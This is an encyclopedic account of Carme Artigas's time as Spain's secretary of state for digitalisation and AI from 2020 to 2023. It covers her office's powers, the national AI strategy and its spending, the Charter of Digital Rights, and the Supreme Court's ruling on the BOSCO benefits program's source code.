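# Carme Artigas as Spain's Secretary of State for Digitalisation and AI, 2020–2023

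## The appointment and the powers of the new office

Carme Artigas, a Spanish data analysis entrepreneur, was secretary of state for digitalisation and artificial intelligence from January 2020 to December 2023. It was the first Spanish government post with AI in its title. In Spain, a secretary of state ranks directly below a minister and runs a policy area but is not in the cabinet. Artigas headed the Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, known by its Spanish initials, SEDIA. In those four years, SEDIA worked mainly on a general digital agenda (Digital Spain 2025), a national AI strategy (the ENIA), a non-binding Charter of Digital Rights, and Spain's part in negotiating the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence.

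Artigas trained as a chemical engineer in Barcelona and co-founded Synergic Partners, a data company that the telecoms group Telefónica bought in 2015. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation announced her appointment in *The Government strengthens the area of digital transformation* (2020), which lists more than 25 years in technology and telecommunications, a seat on the board of the Spanish Association of Directors and work with the Elcano Royal Institute, a Madrid think tank, but no earlier post in government.

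### How the government created the post

Spanish law lets the prime minister create and abolish ministries and secretariats of state by royal decree. Pedro Sánchez used that power on 12 January 2020 to divide a new government into 22 ministries. *Real Decreto 2/2020, de 12 de enero* (BOE, the official state gazette, 2020) created a Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation, whose responsibilities included developing and promoting artificial intelligence. The ministry had three secretariats of state: one for the economy and business support, one for telecommunications and digital infrastructure, and one for digitalisation and artificial intelligence (SEDIA).

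In 2018 the economy ministry had only two secretariats of state (BOE, 2018). One of them, for "Digital Advancement", handled digital policy, and Sánchez abolished it in the same decree that created SEDIA. Digital policy now had two secretaries of state instead of one. SEDIA also took over the General Secretariat of Digital Administration, a large service from the Ministry of Territorial Policy that was responsible for the digital transformation of the whole central administration. A good part of the new office's work therefore already existed under other names, and AI was added to it.

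The Council of Ministers, Spain's cabinet, appointed Artigas on 14 January, according to a later notice from the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation (2020) on its management team. For the next six weeks her office had no detailed list of duties, and a transitional clause in the January decree kept the old units and jobs going. Article 8 of BOE's *Real Decreto 403/2020, de 25 de febrero* (2020), in force from 27 February, then set out SEDIA's duties.

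### What the office was for

The consolidated text of article 8 does not reliably describe the job as it stood in 2020, because the government amended the article in March 2021, March 2023 and August 2023, according to the annotated copy in Ministerio de Hacienda's *Real Decreto 403/2020, de 25 de febrero* (2020). The 2023 amendments put private-sector cybersecurity in a unit directly under the secretary of state, added another unit for grants, and attached AESIA, the new AI supervision agency, to the ministry through SEDIA.

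The March 2021 amendment is more useful for working out the original remit. *Real Decreto 147/2021, de 9 de marzo* (BOE, 2021) created a Directorate-General for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence under Artigas. According to its preamble, the directorate-general took over some of the functions of Artigas's office, SEDIA, along with the subdirectorates that had reported to SEDIA. Artigas's office therefore carried out those functions itself before the amendment, although the directorate-general's list of 26 functions may also include new ones.

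After the change the secretary of state kept the direction of e-government: digital public services, cooperation with regional and local administrations on them, international representation on digital matters, and the ministry's powers over internet names ending in .es. The directorate-general took on the rest of the policy work. Its duties included:

- general policy on the digital transformation of the economy and society
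- writing, coordinating and evaluating the national AI strategy
- rules and ethics for AI and for other technologies such as cloud computing
- research programmes in AI, including open data for them
- digital skills, start-ups and access to digital services

The list also includes powers to supervise, inspect and penalise, but these concern the "digital society" (companies that certify electronic signatures, for example) and the cybersecurity of digital services. For AI, the list covers strategy, ethics, research and the preparation of rules. Artigas had no specific power to inspect an AI system or fine its maker, and in 2020 neither Spain nor the EU had an AI law to enforce.

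### The chain of command

Artigas reported to Nadia Calviño, minister of economic affairs and digital transformation and initially also third vice-president of the government. Article 8 places SEDIA under the minister's "superior direction". Artigas's counterpart at the telecommunications secretariat was Roberto Sánchez, a career official whom the cabinet appointed on the same day. His secretariat was responsible for broadband and the radio frequencies for 5G, so the physical networks that digital policy depends on were outside Artigas's remit. The national statistics institute was also outside her remit, under the economy secretariat.

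Portal de la Transparencia's *Ministerio de Asuntos Económicos y Transformación Digital*, an organisation chart from the caretaker government of 2023, shows the subdirectorates within the new office. The General Secretariat of Digital Administration, whose head held the rank of undersecretary, had five, for planning, public services, infrastructure, internal services and technology purchasing. The Directorate-General for Digitalisation and AI had four, covering AI and related technologies, the data economy, the digital society, and talent and entrepreneurship.

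The secretary of state automatically chairs Red.es, a public company that carries out digital programmes. The ministry oversees the National Cybersecurity Institute (INCIBE), a state-owned company, through SEDIA, but article 8 does not make the secretary of state INCIBE's chair.

### What Artigas could decide alone

Spain's general law on the public sector gives every secretary of state powers of their own, and Artigas used one within weeks. In BOE's *Resolución de 4 de marzo de 2020* (2020), she named five deputy directors-general in the digital administration service without needing a superior's approval. Anyone who objected could go to court or ask Artigas to reconsider. The general law also let the office manage its own budget, sign contracts and award grants.

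She had much less authority over the structure and staffing of her office. Even the appointment of her chief of staff, Lucía Velasco, was issued in Calviño's name after notice to the cabinet (BOE, 2020). Setting up a small unit inside SEDIA required an order from Calviño and prior authorisation from the minister for territorial policy and public administration. A new directorate-general required a royal decree from the full cabinet. In 2021 the cabinet also had to agree that the head of the new directorate need not be a civil servant, an exception the government justified by the need for someone who knew private industry.

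SEDIA could draft and propose legislation, but decrees needed the cabinet's approval, and statutes and the annual budget needed parliament's. Calviño, as minister, presented the ministry's programme to the economy committee of Congress on 13 February 2020, in a speech that the Ministerio de Asuntos Económicos y Transformación Digital published as *Comparecencia de la Vicepresidenta Tercera y Ministra de Asuntos Económicos* (2020).

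SEDIA also took on technical work for other ministries. A pandemic order, reproduced in Ayuntamiento de Granada's *Normativa*, directed it to build a chatbot to answer the public's questions over WhatsApp. SEDIA's AI subdirectorate owned and ran the tool. The Health Ministry supplied the official information and remained legally responsible for the personal data.

### The Data Office and the AI Advisory Council

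The pandemic also gave Calviño a reason to create the Data Office. The founding order, BOE's *Orden ETD/803/2020, de 31 de julio* (2020), notes that officials had already proposed such a unit while preparing the February decree, and that many EU countries had a chief data officer. It then cites the data projects and apps launched during the epidemic, which no single body in the central administration was coordinating.

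The office reported directly to Artigas and had five functions. It was to design ways for companies, citizens and public bodies to share data securely; set standards for how the central administration managed and analysed data; build a centre of expertise in advanced analysis, so that officials could base policy on evidence; train other ministries; and coordinate their data projects within EU programmes. The order did not give the office power to make other ministries hand over data or follow a standard.

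The Data Office's second task also overlapped with the work of the digital administration service, which Article 9 of the February decree had already made responsible for policy and strategy on data management in the central administration. Both units answered to Artigas, who could settle disputes between them, but the order does not define the boundary between their remits.

The AI Advisory Council was also set up in 2020, to advise the government on AI policy. Newsbook's *El avance hacia la economía del dato* (2022), a trade-press article, lists it among the four main measures in the data and AI part of the digital agenda, alongside the ENIA, the Data Office and a cloud strategy. There is less evidence of what the council did. A progress report on the ENIA by the Ministerio de Asuntos Económicos y Transformación Digital (2023) lists it under responsible AI and governance, but the single-line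 entry records only its creation and doesn't show whether its advice changed any decision.

In June 2024, after Artigas had left, the government set up an International AI Advisory Council with a more explicit brief. Under the order in BOE (2024), its members comment on the 2024 version of the AI strategy and propose changes, advise on how to assess the effects of AI on industry, public administration and society, and suggest lines of thinking for AESIA to develop.

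### The recovery plan and the 30% claim

Much of SEDIA's funding depended on the recovery plan, Spain's programme for spending its share of the EU's post-pandemic money. The plan combines grants and loans, and its two main priorities are the green transition and digital transformation. It runs to 2026 and has 30 components, each a package of reforms and investments. The European Commission pays in instalments as Spain meets agreed targets.

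SEDIA prepared for this money early. The order that created the Data Office also created a Planning and Programme Execution Division. Like the Data Office, it reported directly to Artigas. Its staff planned how to draw on European funds and prepared the budgets of SEDIA, Red.es and INCIBE. They also handled most of SEDIA's contracts and followed up grants and loans after payment, including when recipients became insolvent. The government cited the expected European money as one reason for adding the directorate-general in 2021.

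According to an official CV of Artigas, SEDIA managed almost 30% of Spain's European recovery funds. This is hard to reconcile with the sums involved. The original 2021 plan came to about €69.5 billion in grants, so one secretariat of state would have managed some €20 billion. In October 2023 the EU approved an enlarged plan of about €163 billion, with most of the increase in loans, and 30% of that would be close to €49 billion.

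The number more likely comes from the digital share of the whole plan. When the European Commission assessed the plan in June 2021, it counted 28.2% of the money as support for the digital transition. But SEDIA did not run all of that spending. The telecommunications secretariat was responsible for broadband and 5G and had its own unit for running programmes, and other ministries had digital projects in areas such as schools and the courts.

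BOE's *Real Decreto 204/2023, de 28 de marzo* (2023) assigns supervision of the plan as a whole to the economy secretariat, not SEDIA. The secretariat's Directorate-General for Economic Policy followed all 30 components and took part in the meetings with the Commission. A separate unit under the ministry's undersecretary coordinated European funds.

SEDIA's portion was still large for a new office. Red.es alone ran a voucher scheme of about €3 billion, a little over 4% of the original plan, to help small companies buy digital tools. Nearly 30% of the original plan went to digital measures, and SEDIA managed part of them, but its exact share is unclear without a breakdown of spending by secretariat of state.

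### The departure

Sánchez reorganised the government again after the general election of July 2023. Ministerio de Hacienda's *Real Decreto 829/2023, de 20 de noviembre* (2023) repealed the decree that had created SEDIA and its parent ministry. Digital policy moved from Calviño's department to its own ministry. Crónica Económica reported the change as part of a wider expansion of the government's economic side. José Luis Escrivá became the minister, so Artigas had a new superior for the last weeks of Spain's Council presidency, its six-month turn chairing the member states' negotiations.

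Negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act in the second week of December. Artigas announced her resignation on 19 December, and a royal decree of 27 December ended her appointment.

After Artigas left, BOE's *Real Decreto 210/2024, de 27 de febrero* (2024) kept SEDIA under the same name inside the new digital ministry. BOE's *Resolución de 6 de marzo de 2025* (2025) shows that the office was still filling posts in March 2025. Mayte Ledo succeeded Artigas, and María González Veracruz, until then secretary of state for telecommunications, took over from Ledo in September 2024.

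## The digital agenda and the national AI strategy

On 23 July 2020, six months into Artigas's time in office, Pedro Sánchez presented Digital Spain 2025, a general plan for broadband, digital skills, public services and industry. It had nearly 50 measures and ten priorities, one of which covered AI and the data economy. According to La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez presents Digital Spain 2025 Agenda* (2020), a release from the prime minister's office, the agenda would mobilise about €70 billion in 2020–2022. About €20 billion of that would be public money, including some €15 billion from the EU. The other €50 billion was an estimate of private investment.

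Each priority had its own target, nearly all of them for 2025:

| Priority | Target |
|---|---|
| Connectivity | 100 Mbps coverage for the whole population |
| 5G | All radio spectrum ready for 5G |
| Digital skills | 80% of people with basic skills, half of them women |
| Cybersecurity | 20,000 specialists in cybersecurity, AI and data |
| Public services | 50% available through a mobile app |
| Digital business | 25% of small and medium-sized companies' turnover from e-commerce |
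| Digital projects in key industries | 10% lower CO2 emissions through digitalisation |
| Audiovisual industry | 30% more production in Spain |
| Data economy and AI | At least 25% of companies using AI and big data |
| Digital rights | A charter of digital rights |

The AI target did not specify what size of company counted or whether a company had to use both AI and big data. Both points affect whether Spain met it.

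The government later extended the agenda in *España Digital 2026* (Digital Spain 2026), which keeps the ten priorities and adds two programmes that cut across them: PERTE, for large strategic projects in the recovery plan, and RETECH, for joint technology projects between regions. RETECH later became the largest item in Spain's AI spending.

### From the agenda to the ENIA

In the agenda's chapter on data and AI, the Spanish government concluded that the country needed a national AI strategy. It already had a narrower strategy for research, the *Estrategia Española de I+D+I en Inteligencia Artificial* (2019), which it had described as a first step towards a national one.

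Sánchez presented the ENIA on 2 December 2020. SEDIA had written it with a working group from other ministries. Gobierno de España's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2020) arranges its 30 measures under six axes. One measure from each:

- **Research and innovation:** R&D "missions", large projects that apply AI to social problems (measure 7)
- **Skills and talent:** the SpAIn Talent Hub, a programme to attract and keep AI specialists (measure 10)
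- **Data and infrastructure:** a national plan for language technology (measure 14)
- **AI in companies:** the Green Algorithms programme, for AI that uses less energy (measure 20)
- **Public administration:** GobTechLab, a laboratory for new AI services in government (measure 22)
- **Ethics and regulation:** a national quality seal for AI (measure 26)

The Charter of Digital Rights was measure 28, in the sixth axis.

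The ENIA made SEDIA the coordinator of the other ministries' work on AI. This gave Artigas a say over the whole plan but not control of it, because other ministries would fund and carry out some of the measures. The ENIA also provided for a revised version within two years and assigned the AI Advisory Council to evaluate results independently against criteria set in advance.

Fedea (2022), a Spanish economics research foundation, notes that the strategy built on Spain's existing potential, including its infrastructure. Several of the largest grants went to institutions and companies with an established technical base.

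### Why the budget was €600 million in some papers and €500 million in others

Under the ENIA, the government promised €600 million of public money for 2021–2023, plus the Next Tech fund, a public-private venture capital scheme. It hoped this would attract about €3.3 billion of private investment. La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez presents National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2020) adds that the 2021 national budget set aside €330 million for AI and the data economy.

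Other official papers give about €500 million. The difference comes from how the recovery plan divides the spending. Its chapter on the ENIA, Gobierno de España's *Componente 16 Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, budgets €500 million and leaves out the Next Tech fund, the universities and education ministries' measures, and AI projects in areas of public administration such as health, justice and employment. Other parts of the plan paid for those.

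This probably also explains why a later government report counts 20 measures instead of 30. Removing the five public administration measures and the Next Tech fund leaves 24, and the university and education measures could account for the remaining difference of four. Neither document lists the 20, so the exact match is uncertain.

The recovery plan's estimate of private money was also much lower. It was based on each public euro bringing in three private ones, for a total of about €2 billion, which implies a private share of around €1.5 billion. The estimate left out the Next Tech fund, which may explain part of the difference from €3.3 billion.

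The plan also called for SEDIA and its partners to use almost €300 million of the €500 million in 2021, about €114 million in 2022 and €87 million in 2023.

### What the government had delivered by May 2023

The fullest account of delivery during Artigas's tenure comes from the government itself. Gobierno de España's *Informe sobre los avances en la Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2023) gives a budget and a status for each programme as of May 2023. Adding up its budget table by axis produces these totals:

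| Axis | Budget listed (€m) | Fully awarded (€m) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Research and innovation | 152.0 | 50.0 |
| Skills and talent | 65.4 | 1.4 |
| Data and infrastructure | 88.6 | 22.0 |
| AI in companies | 233.7 | 105.0 |
| Public administration | 100.0 | 0 |
| Ethics and regulation | 4.3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **644.0** | **178.4** |

About 28% of the listed money had been fully awarded seven months before the end of the three-year period. The table includes funds from other parts of the recovery plan, so the €644 million is not directly comparable with the €500 million budget.

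The 28% figure is slightly too low. The table lists language technology as mixed and the whole ethics axis as pending, but the detailed entries show about €14 million in completed language grants and agreements, and a contract already awarded in the ethics axis. Counting both raises the share to just over 30%.

Most of the money was awarded through two calls for proposals in 2021. The R&D missions call gave €50 million to five projects in agriculture, health and energy. A large company had to lead each project, working with a public research body and at least five small or medium-sized companies. In all, 78 organisations took part. One project set up a federated AI network for health research, and another worked on the food production chain. The recovery plan had included a call of about €100 million. The government later counted another €68.5 million of RETECH projects towards the same aims.

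The other call, run by Red.es, was for putting AI into companies' production and other everyday business processes. It gave €105 million to 217 companies, 69% of them small or medium-sized, for technology fairly close to the market. Just over half of the proposals came from outside the information technology sector.

Quantum Spain received €22 million as a direct grant, without a competition. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center led a consortium with 12 other members to build a quantum computer, connect it to the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer and let companies and public bodies use it over the internet. The remaining €1.4 million paid for a chair in AI and democracy with the European University Institute and the Institute for Democratic Governance.

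Much of the rest was still going through administrative procedures. The call for the excellence network, which had €32 million for joint basic research between universities, had not yet opened. The call for the university-company chairs, worth €16 million, had opened in November 2022, but there were no awards yet. Spain Neurotech, a brain research centre that accounts for €70 million in the table, did not yet legally exist.

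The Green Algorithms programme had a budget of €3.7 million and was out to tender. SEDIA had asked for ideas in November 2021, received 88 responses and presented the programme in December 2022. The contractor was to write a good-practice manual for energy-efficient AI and design a certification scheme for Spanish suppliers.

The quality seal was further along, since the government had awarded the contract. The seal would be voluntary and meant for systems outside the AI Act's high-risk category, whose makers would otherwise have no certificate to show customers. The seal and the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of the AI Act's rules, shared €4.3 million, which was all the money listed for the ethics axis and 0.7% of the total listed.

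The small share does not by itself show that the government neglected ethics, because writing rules, guides and technical standards costs far less than building a quantum computer or funding hundreds of company projects. A better test is whether SEDIA carried out its promised measures, and its record on that is mixed.

The progress report counts calls, awards and participants, but gives no figures for what the funded projects produced or how much private AI investment the strategy attracted. It gives the Next Tech fund's target as up to €4 billion and lists approved operations such as a €20 million investment in the ride-hailing company Cabify. The fund also covered fields such as biotechnology and 3D printing, so its total is a poor measure of AI investment.

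### The register and the observatories

Two of the ENIA's promises concerned the government's own algorithms. GobTechLab was to set up a register of existing and future automated systems in public administration, with an ethical and legal assessment of them. Under measure 27, the government would create observatories to study the legal, ethical and social effects of these systems. The recovery plan also promised observatories.

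The May 2023 report mentions neither, and the only observatories it describes deal with the Spanish language. GobTechLab, which was supposed to run the register, was still drafting its own strategy and planned to work on innovation contests for small companies, blockchain and clear official writing.

Meanwhile, the administration was using more of the systems that such a register would list. The tax agency had a model to detect false invoices, and the social security system used another to look for fraud in sick leave. The labour ministry was automating inspections with a predictive model that could open penalty proceedings. These uses can have serious consequences for people and companies, so the missing register matters more than its likely cost would suggest.

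The promised register of public algorithms and algorithm observatory did not clearly reappear after Artigas left. None of the 23 initiatives in the 2024 AI strategy mentions either in its title. The closest match is a "Think & Do Tank" inside AESIA, the AI supervision agency, to follow AI trends. It is unclear whether the government created the register or the observatory in some other way.

### Did a quarter of companies adopt AI?

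The yearly survey of companies by INE, the national statistics institute, is a better check on the 25% target than the government's progress report. The recovery plan put the baseline at under 15%. In the first quarter of 2024, just after Artigas left, 12.4% of companies with ten or more employees used AI, according to INE's *Nuevos usos TIC en las empresas 2024* (2024). These two figures show no large rise during her tenure, although the recovery plan does not explain how it measured the baseline.

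According to Newsbook, Spain was then only about two points below the EU average of 13.5%, and Denmark was first at 27.6%.

Adoption then rose quickly. INE's *Survey on the Use of ICT and e-commerce in enterprises* (2025) found 21.1% adoption in the first quarter of 2025, about four points short of the 25% target for that year. INE's *Encuesta sobre el uso de TIC y del comercio electrónico* (2026) found 33.6% in the first quarter of 2026, with 38.2% in services, 29.1% in industry and 22.6% in construction. Spain therefore passed 25% between the two surveys, probably close to the deadline.

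INE planned to introduce a new classification of economic activities in the 2026 survey, so the figures for the last two years may not be strictly comparable. Paid cloud use fell from 44.3% to 39.4% between those years, possibly because of the new classification. But the change is unlikely to explain most of the 12.5-point rise in AI use.

The result also depends on which companies are counted. Only 13.4% of companies with fewer than ten employees used AI in early 2025. Companies of this size are the large majority in Spain, so the country would have been much further from a target that covered all companies.

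The ENIA probably explains little of the increase. The value chains call supported 217 companies, while INE's sample alone includes around 15,000 with ten or more employees. Most of the rise came after early 2024, by which time tools like chatbots had made AI much easier to adopt without a grant. The strategy may have helped indirectly, through training or the example of funded projects, but the adoption figures cannot show whether it did.

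### The 2024 strategy

The revised ENIA, promised within two years, took more than three. It came out in 2024 under the new digital minister, José Luis Escrivá, who presented it as a way to reinforce and speed up the original strategy. *Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial 2024* (Gobierno de España, 2024) attributes the update mainly to the leap in computing power and in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

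The 2024 strategy replaced the ENIA's six axes with three: building capacity, spreading AI through government and companies, and making AI transparent and responsible. It also put more emphasis on supercomputing and data centres, and gave AESIA a central role. Its most visible project was ALIA, a family of open language models in Spanish and the country's other official languages. ALIA drew on the ENIA's language technology plan, but in May 2023 the government was still defining or processing €43.3 million of that plan.

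It includes an updated account of the earlier spending, which reaches €600 million by April 2024. That nominally matches the amount originally promised in the ENIA, but more than half of it, €317 million, is a single line that combines RETECH with innovation contracts from INCIBE, the cybersecurity institute. The AI part of RETECH was €125 million in May 2023. The programmes outside that combined line total about €283 million.

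Some of the delayed programmes moved forward. The government had put €25.8 million into 23 university chairs, which now covered cybersecurity as well as AI, and the excellence network's €32 million appears among the programmes already under way. Funding for language technology fell from €66.6 million to €23.85 million. Funding for ethics and regulation fell to €3.3 million, and the description of that work mentions guides to the AI Act, AESIA and the Charter, but no finished quality seal.

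With the recovery money due to run out, the government planned to use €300 million from the EU's regional development fund to keep the existing projects going.

### The delay to Spain Neurotech

The April 2024 account omits Spain Neurotech. Measure 4 of the ENIA had proposed national technology centres focused on neurotechnology, and Spain Neurotech became one of the government's showcase projects. It would study the human brain, develop technology for treating disease and have a department for "neurorights", the protection of people's brain data and mental privacy.

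In December 2022 the government signed a protocol with the Madrid region and the Autonomous University of Madrid. According to La Moncloa's *Signing of the protocol with the Community of Madrid* (2022), the centre would receive €200 million by 2037, have around 200 researchers and associated staff, and start work in 2023 by recruiting its managers. Five months later the consortium was still being set up, and the progress report listed the recovery plan's contribution as €70 million, rather than the protocol's €40 million.

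The partners signed the agreement to create the consortium on 27 December 2024, a year after Artigas's departure. The total was still €200 million. The central government would pay 60%, with €40 million from the recovery plan straight after signing and €80 million between 2026 and 2037 (La Moncloa, 2024). The Madrid region would pay 39% and the university 1%. Responsibility had also moved away from the digital ministry, and the science ministry issued the *Resolución de 30 de diciembre de 2024* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025) with the text of the agreement.

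By September 2025 the consortium was a legal body, and Boletín Oficial del Estado (2025) published an agreement for state lawyers to assist it. OECD's *Spain Neurotech* (2025), an entry in its AI policy database last updated that December, still describes the centre's research in the future tense.

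## The Charter of Digital Rights

The Charter of Digital Rights sets out how the Spanish government thinks people's rights should apply online and to technologies such as AI. Both Digital Spain 2025 and the ENIA had promised it. It has 28 articles and is not binding. SEDIA organised the work, a group of outside experts drafted it, and Pedro Sánchez presented the final text on 14 July 2021.

### The drafting

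SEDIA started the process on 15 June 2020 by convening an advisory group. Fundación Pablo VI, which took part in the consultation, counted 17 members, including lawyers, technology consultants and representatives of internet users. The final text, Gobierno de España's *Carta Derechos Digitales* (2021), thanks 18 people by name. Tomás de la Quadra-Salcedo, a law professor and former justice minister, coordinated them. Two ministries and the data protection authority (AEPD) also sent representatives.

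SEDIA consulted the public twice. The first consultation ran alongside the experts' early work, before there was a text. In its *Consulta pública para la elaboración de una Carta de Derechos Digitales*, SEDIA asked what problems a charter should solve, whether Spain needed one and what the alternatives were. The second consultation, on a full draft, opened on 17 November 2020. SEDIA extended its deadline from 4 December to 20 December, according to the trade news site ESMARTCITY (2020). Together, the two rounds drew more than 250 contributions, according to the engineers' association AEIT. SEDIA also sent the draft to the national bioethics committee, which debated it on 27 January 2021 (Comité de Bioética de España (2021)).

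It is unclear exactly who wrote which parts of the charter. SEDIA (2020) credited the proposal to the expert group in the introduction to the November draft. The final version describes the group's work only as its starting point and notes in a footnote that the members did not necessarily agree with every proposal.

The first article became more cautious between the draft and the final version. In the draft, *Carta de Derechos Digitales* (2020), existing fundamental rights were "guaranteed" in the digital environment, and people had identical rights online and offline, subject to legal limits. In the final article, those rights are "applicable", and the sentence about identical rights was removed.

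Artigas presented the draft in November 2020. She called it "an historic day" and Spain "the pioneer country in guaranteeing the protection of digital rights", according to Digital Future Society's press release *Spain, worldwide pioneer on the protection of the citizens Digital Rights* (2020). This was an overstatement, because the Charter is not binding and so guarantees no rights by itself. Spain already had a binding list of digital rights in its 2018 data protection act, which the Charter cites as one of its foundations. Portugal passed a digital rights charter as a law in May 2021, two months before Spain adopted its Charter.

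Artigas also said that the Charter was meant to carry existing rights over to the digital world and add some new ones, such as rights connected with AI and neurotechnologies. The preamble to the final text gives a more modest aim, which is to outline how existing fundamental rights apply and describe others that support them, without creating new fundamental rights.

### What the Charter covers

| Part | Articles | Examples |
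|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 1–7 | Data protection, use of pseudonyms, digital inheritance |
| Equality | 8–12 | Internet access, protection of children |
| Participation and public space | 13–18 | Net neutrality, dealings with public bodies |
| Work and business | 19–20 | Disconnecting from work, information about workplace algorithms |
| Specific settings | 21–26 | Health, AI, neurotechnologies |
| Guarantees and effect | 27–28 | Access to courts, follow-up by the government |

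### The articles on AI

Article 25 deals with AI in general. Its first clause requires AI to centre on people and their dignity, pursue the common good and avoid harm. It does not define the common good or name anyone to judge it.

The second clause covers the whole life of an AI system and has three parts:

- **Non-discrimination.** This applies to decisions, to the use of data and to AI-based processes. A hiring tool trained on biased records could therefore be at odds with the article before it rejected anyone.
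- **Transparency and oversight.** Systems should be transparent, auditable, explainable and traceable, with human oversight and governance. The article does not define these terms, but any information that people receive must be accessible and understandable.
- **Accessibility, usability and reliability.** The article sets no minimum standard for any of them.

The third clause gives individuals a right to request human supervision and intervention, and to challenge automated decisions by AI systems that affect them personally or financially. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricted fully automated decisions, but only those with legal or similarly significant effects. The Charter has no such threshold, but its right to request human intervention is weaker than a right to get it.

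Article 18, on public administration, is more specific. It gives people dealing with a public body the right to:

- know about the AI tools in their procedure, including the data, the margin of error and whether the output decides the case
- receive reasons in natural language, covering the legal rules, the technology and how the criteria apply to them
- receive an explanation if an official departs from what the system proposed
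- have a person make any discretionary decision, unless the rules allow automation with adequate safeguards

The article also calls for an assessment of the impact on digital rights when public bodies design algorithms for fully or partly automated decisions. It provides only that the law "may" regulate access to source code.

### Neurorights

Neurotechnologies are devices and methods that record or alter brain activity. Article 26 lists five aims for a future law on them:

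- people's control over their own identity
- self-determination and freedom in making decisions
- the confidentiality and security of brain data, and people's full control over it
- rules for brain-machine interfaces that could affect physical or mental integrity
- protection against decisions based on incomplete, unwanted, unknown or biased data or programs

Under a second clause, the law could set conditions on uses beyond medical treatment, such as improving memory or attention, to protect dignity and equality.

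Both clauses provide only that the law "may" regulate these matters, which parliament could already do. Even if the Charter were binding, article 26 would give a patient no claim against the maker of a brain implant. Artigas had named neurotechnologies as a source of new rights, but the Charter offers something closer to an agenda for legislation. Article 21, on research, is firmer, requiring neuroscience to respect people's dignity, self-determination, privacy and integrity.

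### Legal force

According to the preamble, the Charter "does not have a normative character" and is subject to existing law. *España adopta la Carta de Derechos Digitales* (2021), published two days after the launch by the Centro Europeo del Consumidor en España, an official consumer body, describes the Charter as a guide for future laws and policies. Nobody can therefore win a case by relying on the Charter alone. Many of the rights in it are enforceable, but only through the constitution, the GDPR or other laws that already protect them. A judge may cite the Charter as an aid to interpretation but has no duty to follow it.

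In article 28, the government undertakes to adopt suitable measures to make the Charter effective. The article sets no deadline and names no body to check progress. One later measure was an agreement between Red.es and a group of universities, foundations and associations to create a digital rights observation space. BOE (2024) published the agreement in July 2024, three years after the Charter.

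Parliament cited the Charter in a binding law, the 2022 equality act (Law 15/2022). Under Article 23, the Charter and the ENIA are part of the framework within which public bodies should encourage unbiased, transparent and accountable algorithms. But the duty is mild, since public bodies need only "favour" mechanisms for this where technically feasible.

Lawyers disagree about how useful the Charter is. In *La Carta de Derechos Digitales*, the constitutional lawyer Lorenzo Cotino Hueso prefers to look first at how far existing rights can be extended, because they come with established guarantees. He thinks recognising new rights can have considerable symbolic and educational value, but that only precise wording and effective enforcement will protect people. By that standard, the Charter teaches people about digital rights well but does little to protect them.

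An essay from the drafting period, Telos' *Unos Derechos Digitales para la nueva realidad*, also favours adapting existing rights over inventing new ones. Its more political doubt is whether those in power should grant such a charter or citizens should win the rights themselves. *La nueva Carta de Derechos Digitales en España* (2023), a law journal article, is more open to the possibility of a broader shift. It asks whether the Charter and three EU regulations, on digital services, digital markets and AI, are together leading to a "digital constitutionalism". Only the regulations can bind a company, so the Charter's practical value depends largely on whether lawmakers and officials act on it.

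### When a computer refuses a benefit

Spain's electricity discount, the *bono social*, shows how the Charter compares with the law. It takes 35% off the energy part of the bill for vulnerable consumers and 50% for those in severe difficulty. If a pensioner applied in late 2021, her electricity supplier would enter her details into BOSCO, a government program that checked them against the legal conditions. The program would return one of two main results, that she met the requirements or that she did not, and the supplier would have to follow it.

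If BOSCO refuses her, the Charter and the binding law of the time compare as follows:

| | Charter | Binding law in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Data used, margin of error, whether the system decides | GDPR: meaningful information about the logic and consequences of fully automated decisions |
| Reasons | An explanation in natural language | Administrative procedure law: a duty to give reasons |
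| Human involvement | A right to request it | GDPR: suitable safeguards in any law that authorises the automated decision |
| Challenge | A right to contest the decision | A complaint to consumer services, or court action |
| Source code | The law may regulate access | A freedom of information request, subject to exceptions |

On paper, binding law already gave the pensioner much of what the Charter describes. The Charter mainly added the margin of error, the more detailed explanation and the assessment of digital rights.

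In practice the pensioner would have received very little. In *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025), Spain's Supreme Court found that BOSCO normally gives no reasons for a refusal and that applicants have no separate way to get them. The court also confirmed that the duty to give reasons covers automated decisions. The government had described BOSCO as a mere tool, and the AEPD did not class its results as automated decisions under the GDPR until November 2024. The pensioner's main problem was therefore weak enforcement, which another statement of her rights could not fix.

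### The BOSCO judgment

The Supreme Court case began with Civio, a non-profit that monitors public institutions. In September 2018 it asked for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code. Civio said that the program wrongly refused some widows and asked large families for a consent that the rules did not require.

In February 2019 the transparency council, which reviews refused information requests, ordered the ministry to release the specification and test results. It let the ministry withhold the code as intellectual property. Two courts upheld that decision, in December 2021 and April 2024. They also accepted that publishing the code could help attackers reach sensitive records, such as those on disability or gender violence.

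The Tribunal Supremo overturned both rulings on 11 September 2025 and ordered the government to give Civio the code. It accepted that the state owned the copyright but gave this less weight because the state had written the program for a public purpose, not to compete in a market. On security, it reasoned that releasing any program's code makes the program somewhat more exposed, and if that justified refusal, no one could ever obtain public source code. It added that outside scrutiny can reveal weaknesses early and that the code contained no applicants' data. A description of how BOSCO was meant to work was not enough, since only the code would show whether the program followed the law.

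The Charter of Digital Rights appears once in the judgment, in a quotation from article 23 of the 2022 equality act. The court based its decision on the constitutional right of access to public information, the 2013 transparency act and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. It used the equality act only as one of several signs that the law favours open algorithms, so Civio would very probably have won without the Charter of Digital Rights.

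BOSCO predates Artigas's appointment and belongs to the ministry for ecological transition, so the case is a better test of the Charter's influence on the rest of the government than of SEDIA. State lawyers were still opposing release of the code in 2025, four years after the Charter's adoption. This did not contradict the Charter, which does not guarantee access to code. The failure to give individual applicants reasons for decisions is harder to reconcile with article 18.

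Civio (2025) called the judgment "a giant step towards algorithmic transparency", but according to its management report, it still did not have BOSCO's code at the end of that year. Vink (2026) reports in *Hidden automated decisions for social services* that in August 2026 Civio was preparing new requests based on the ruling, including for algorithms in social security and public employment services. It is unclear whether the government had handed over the code by then.

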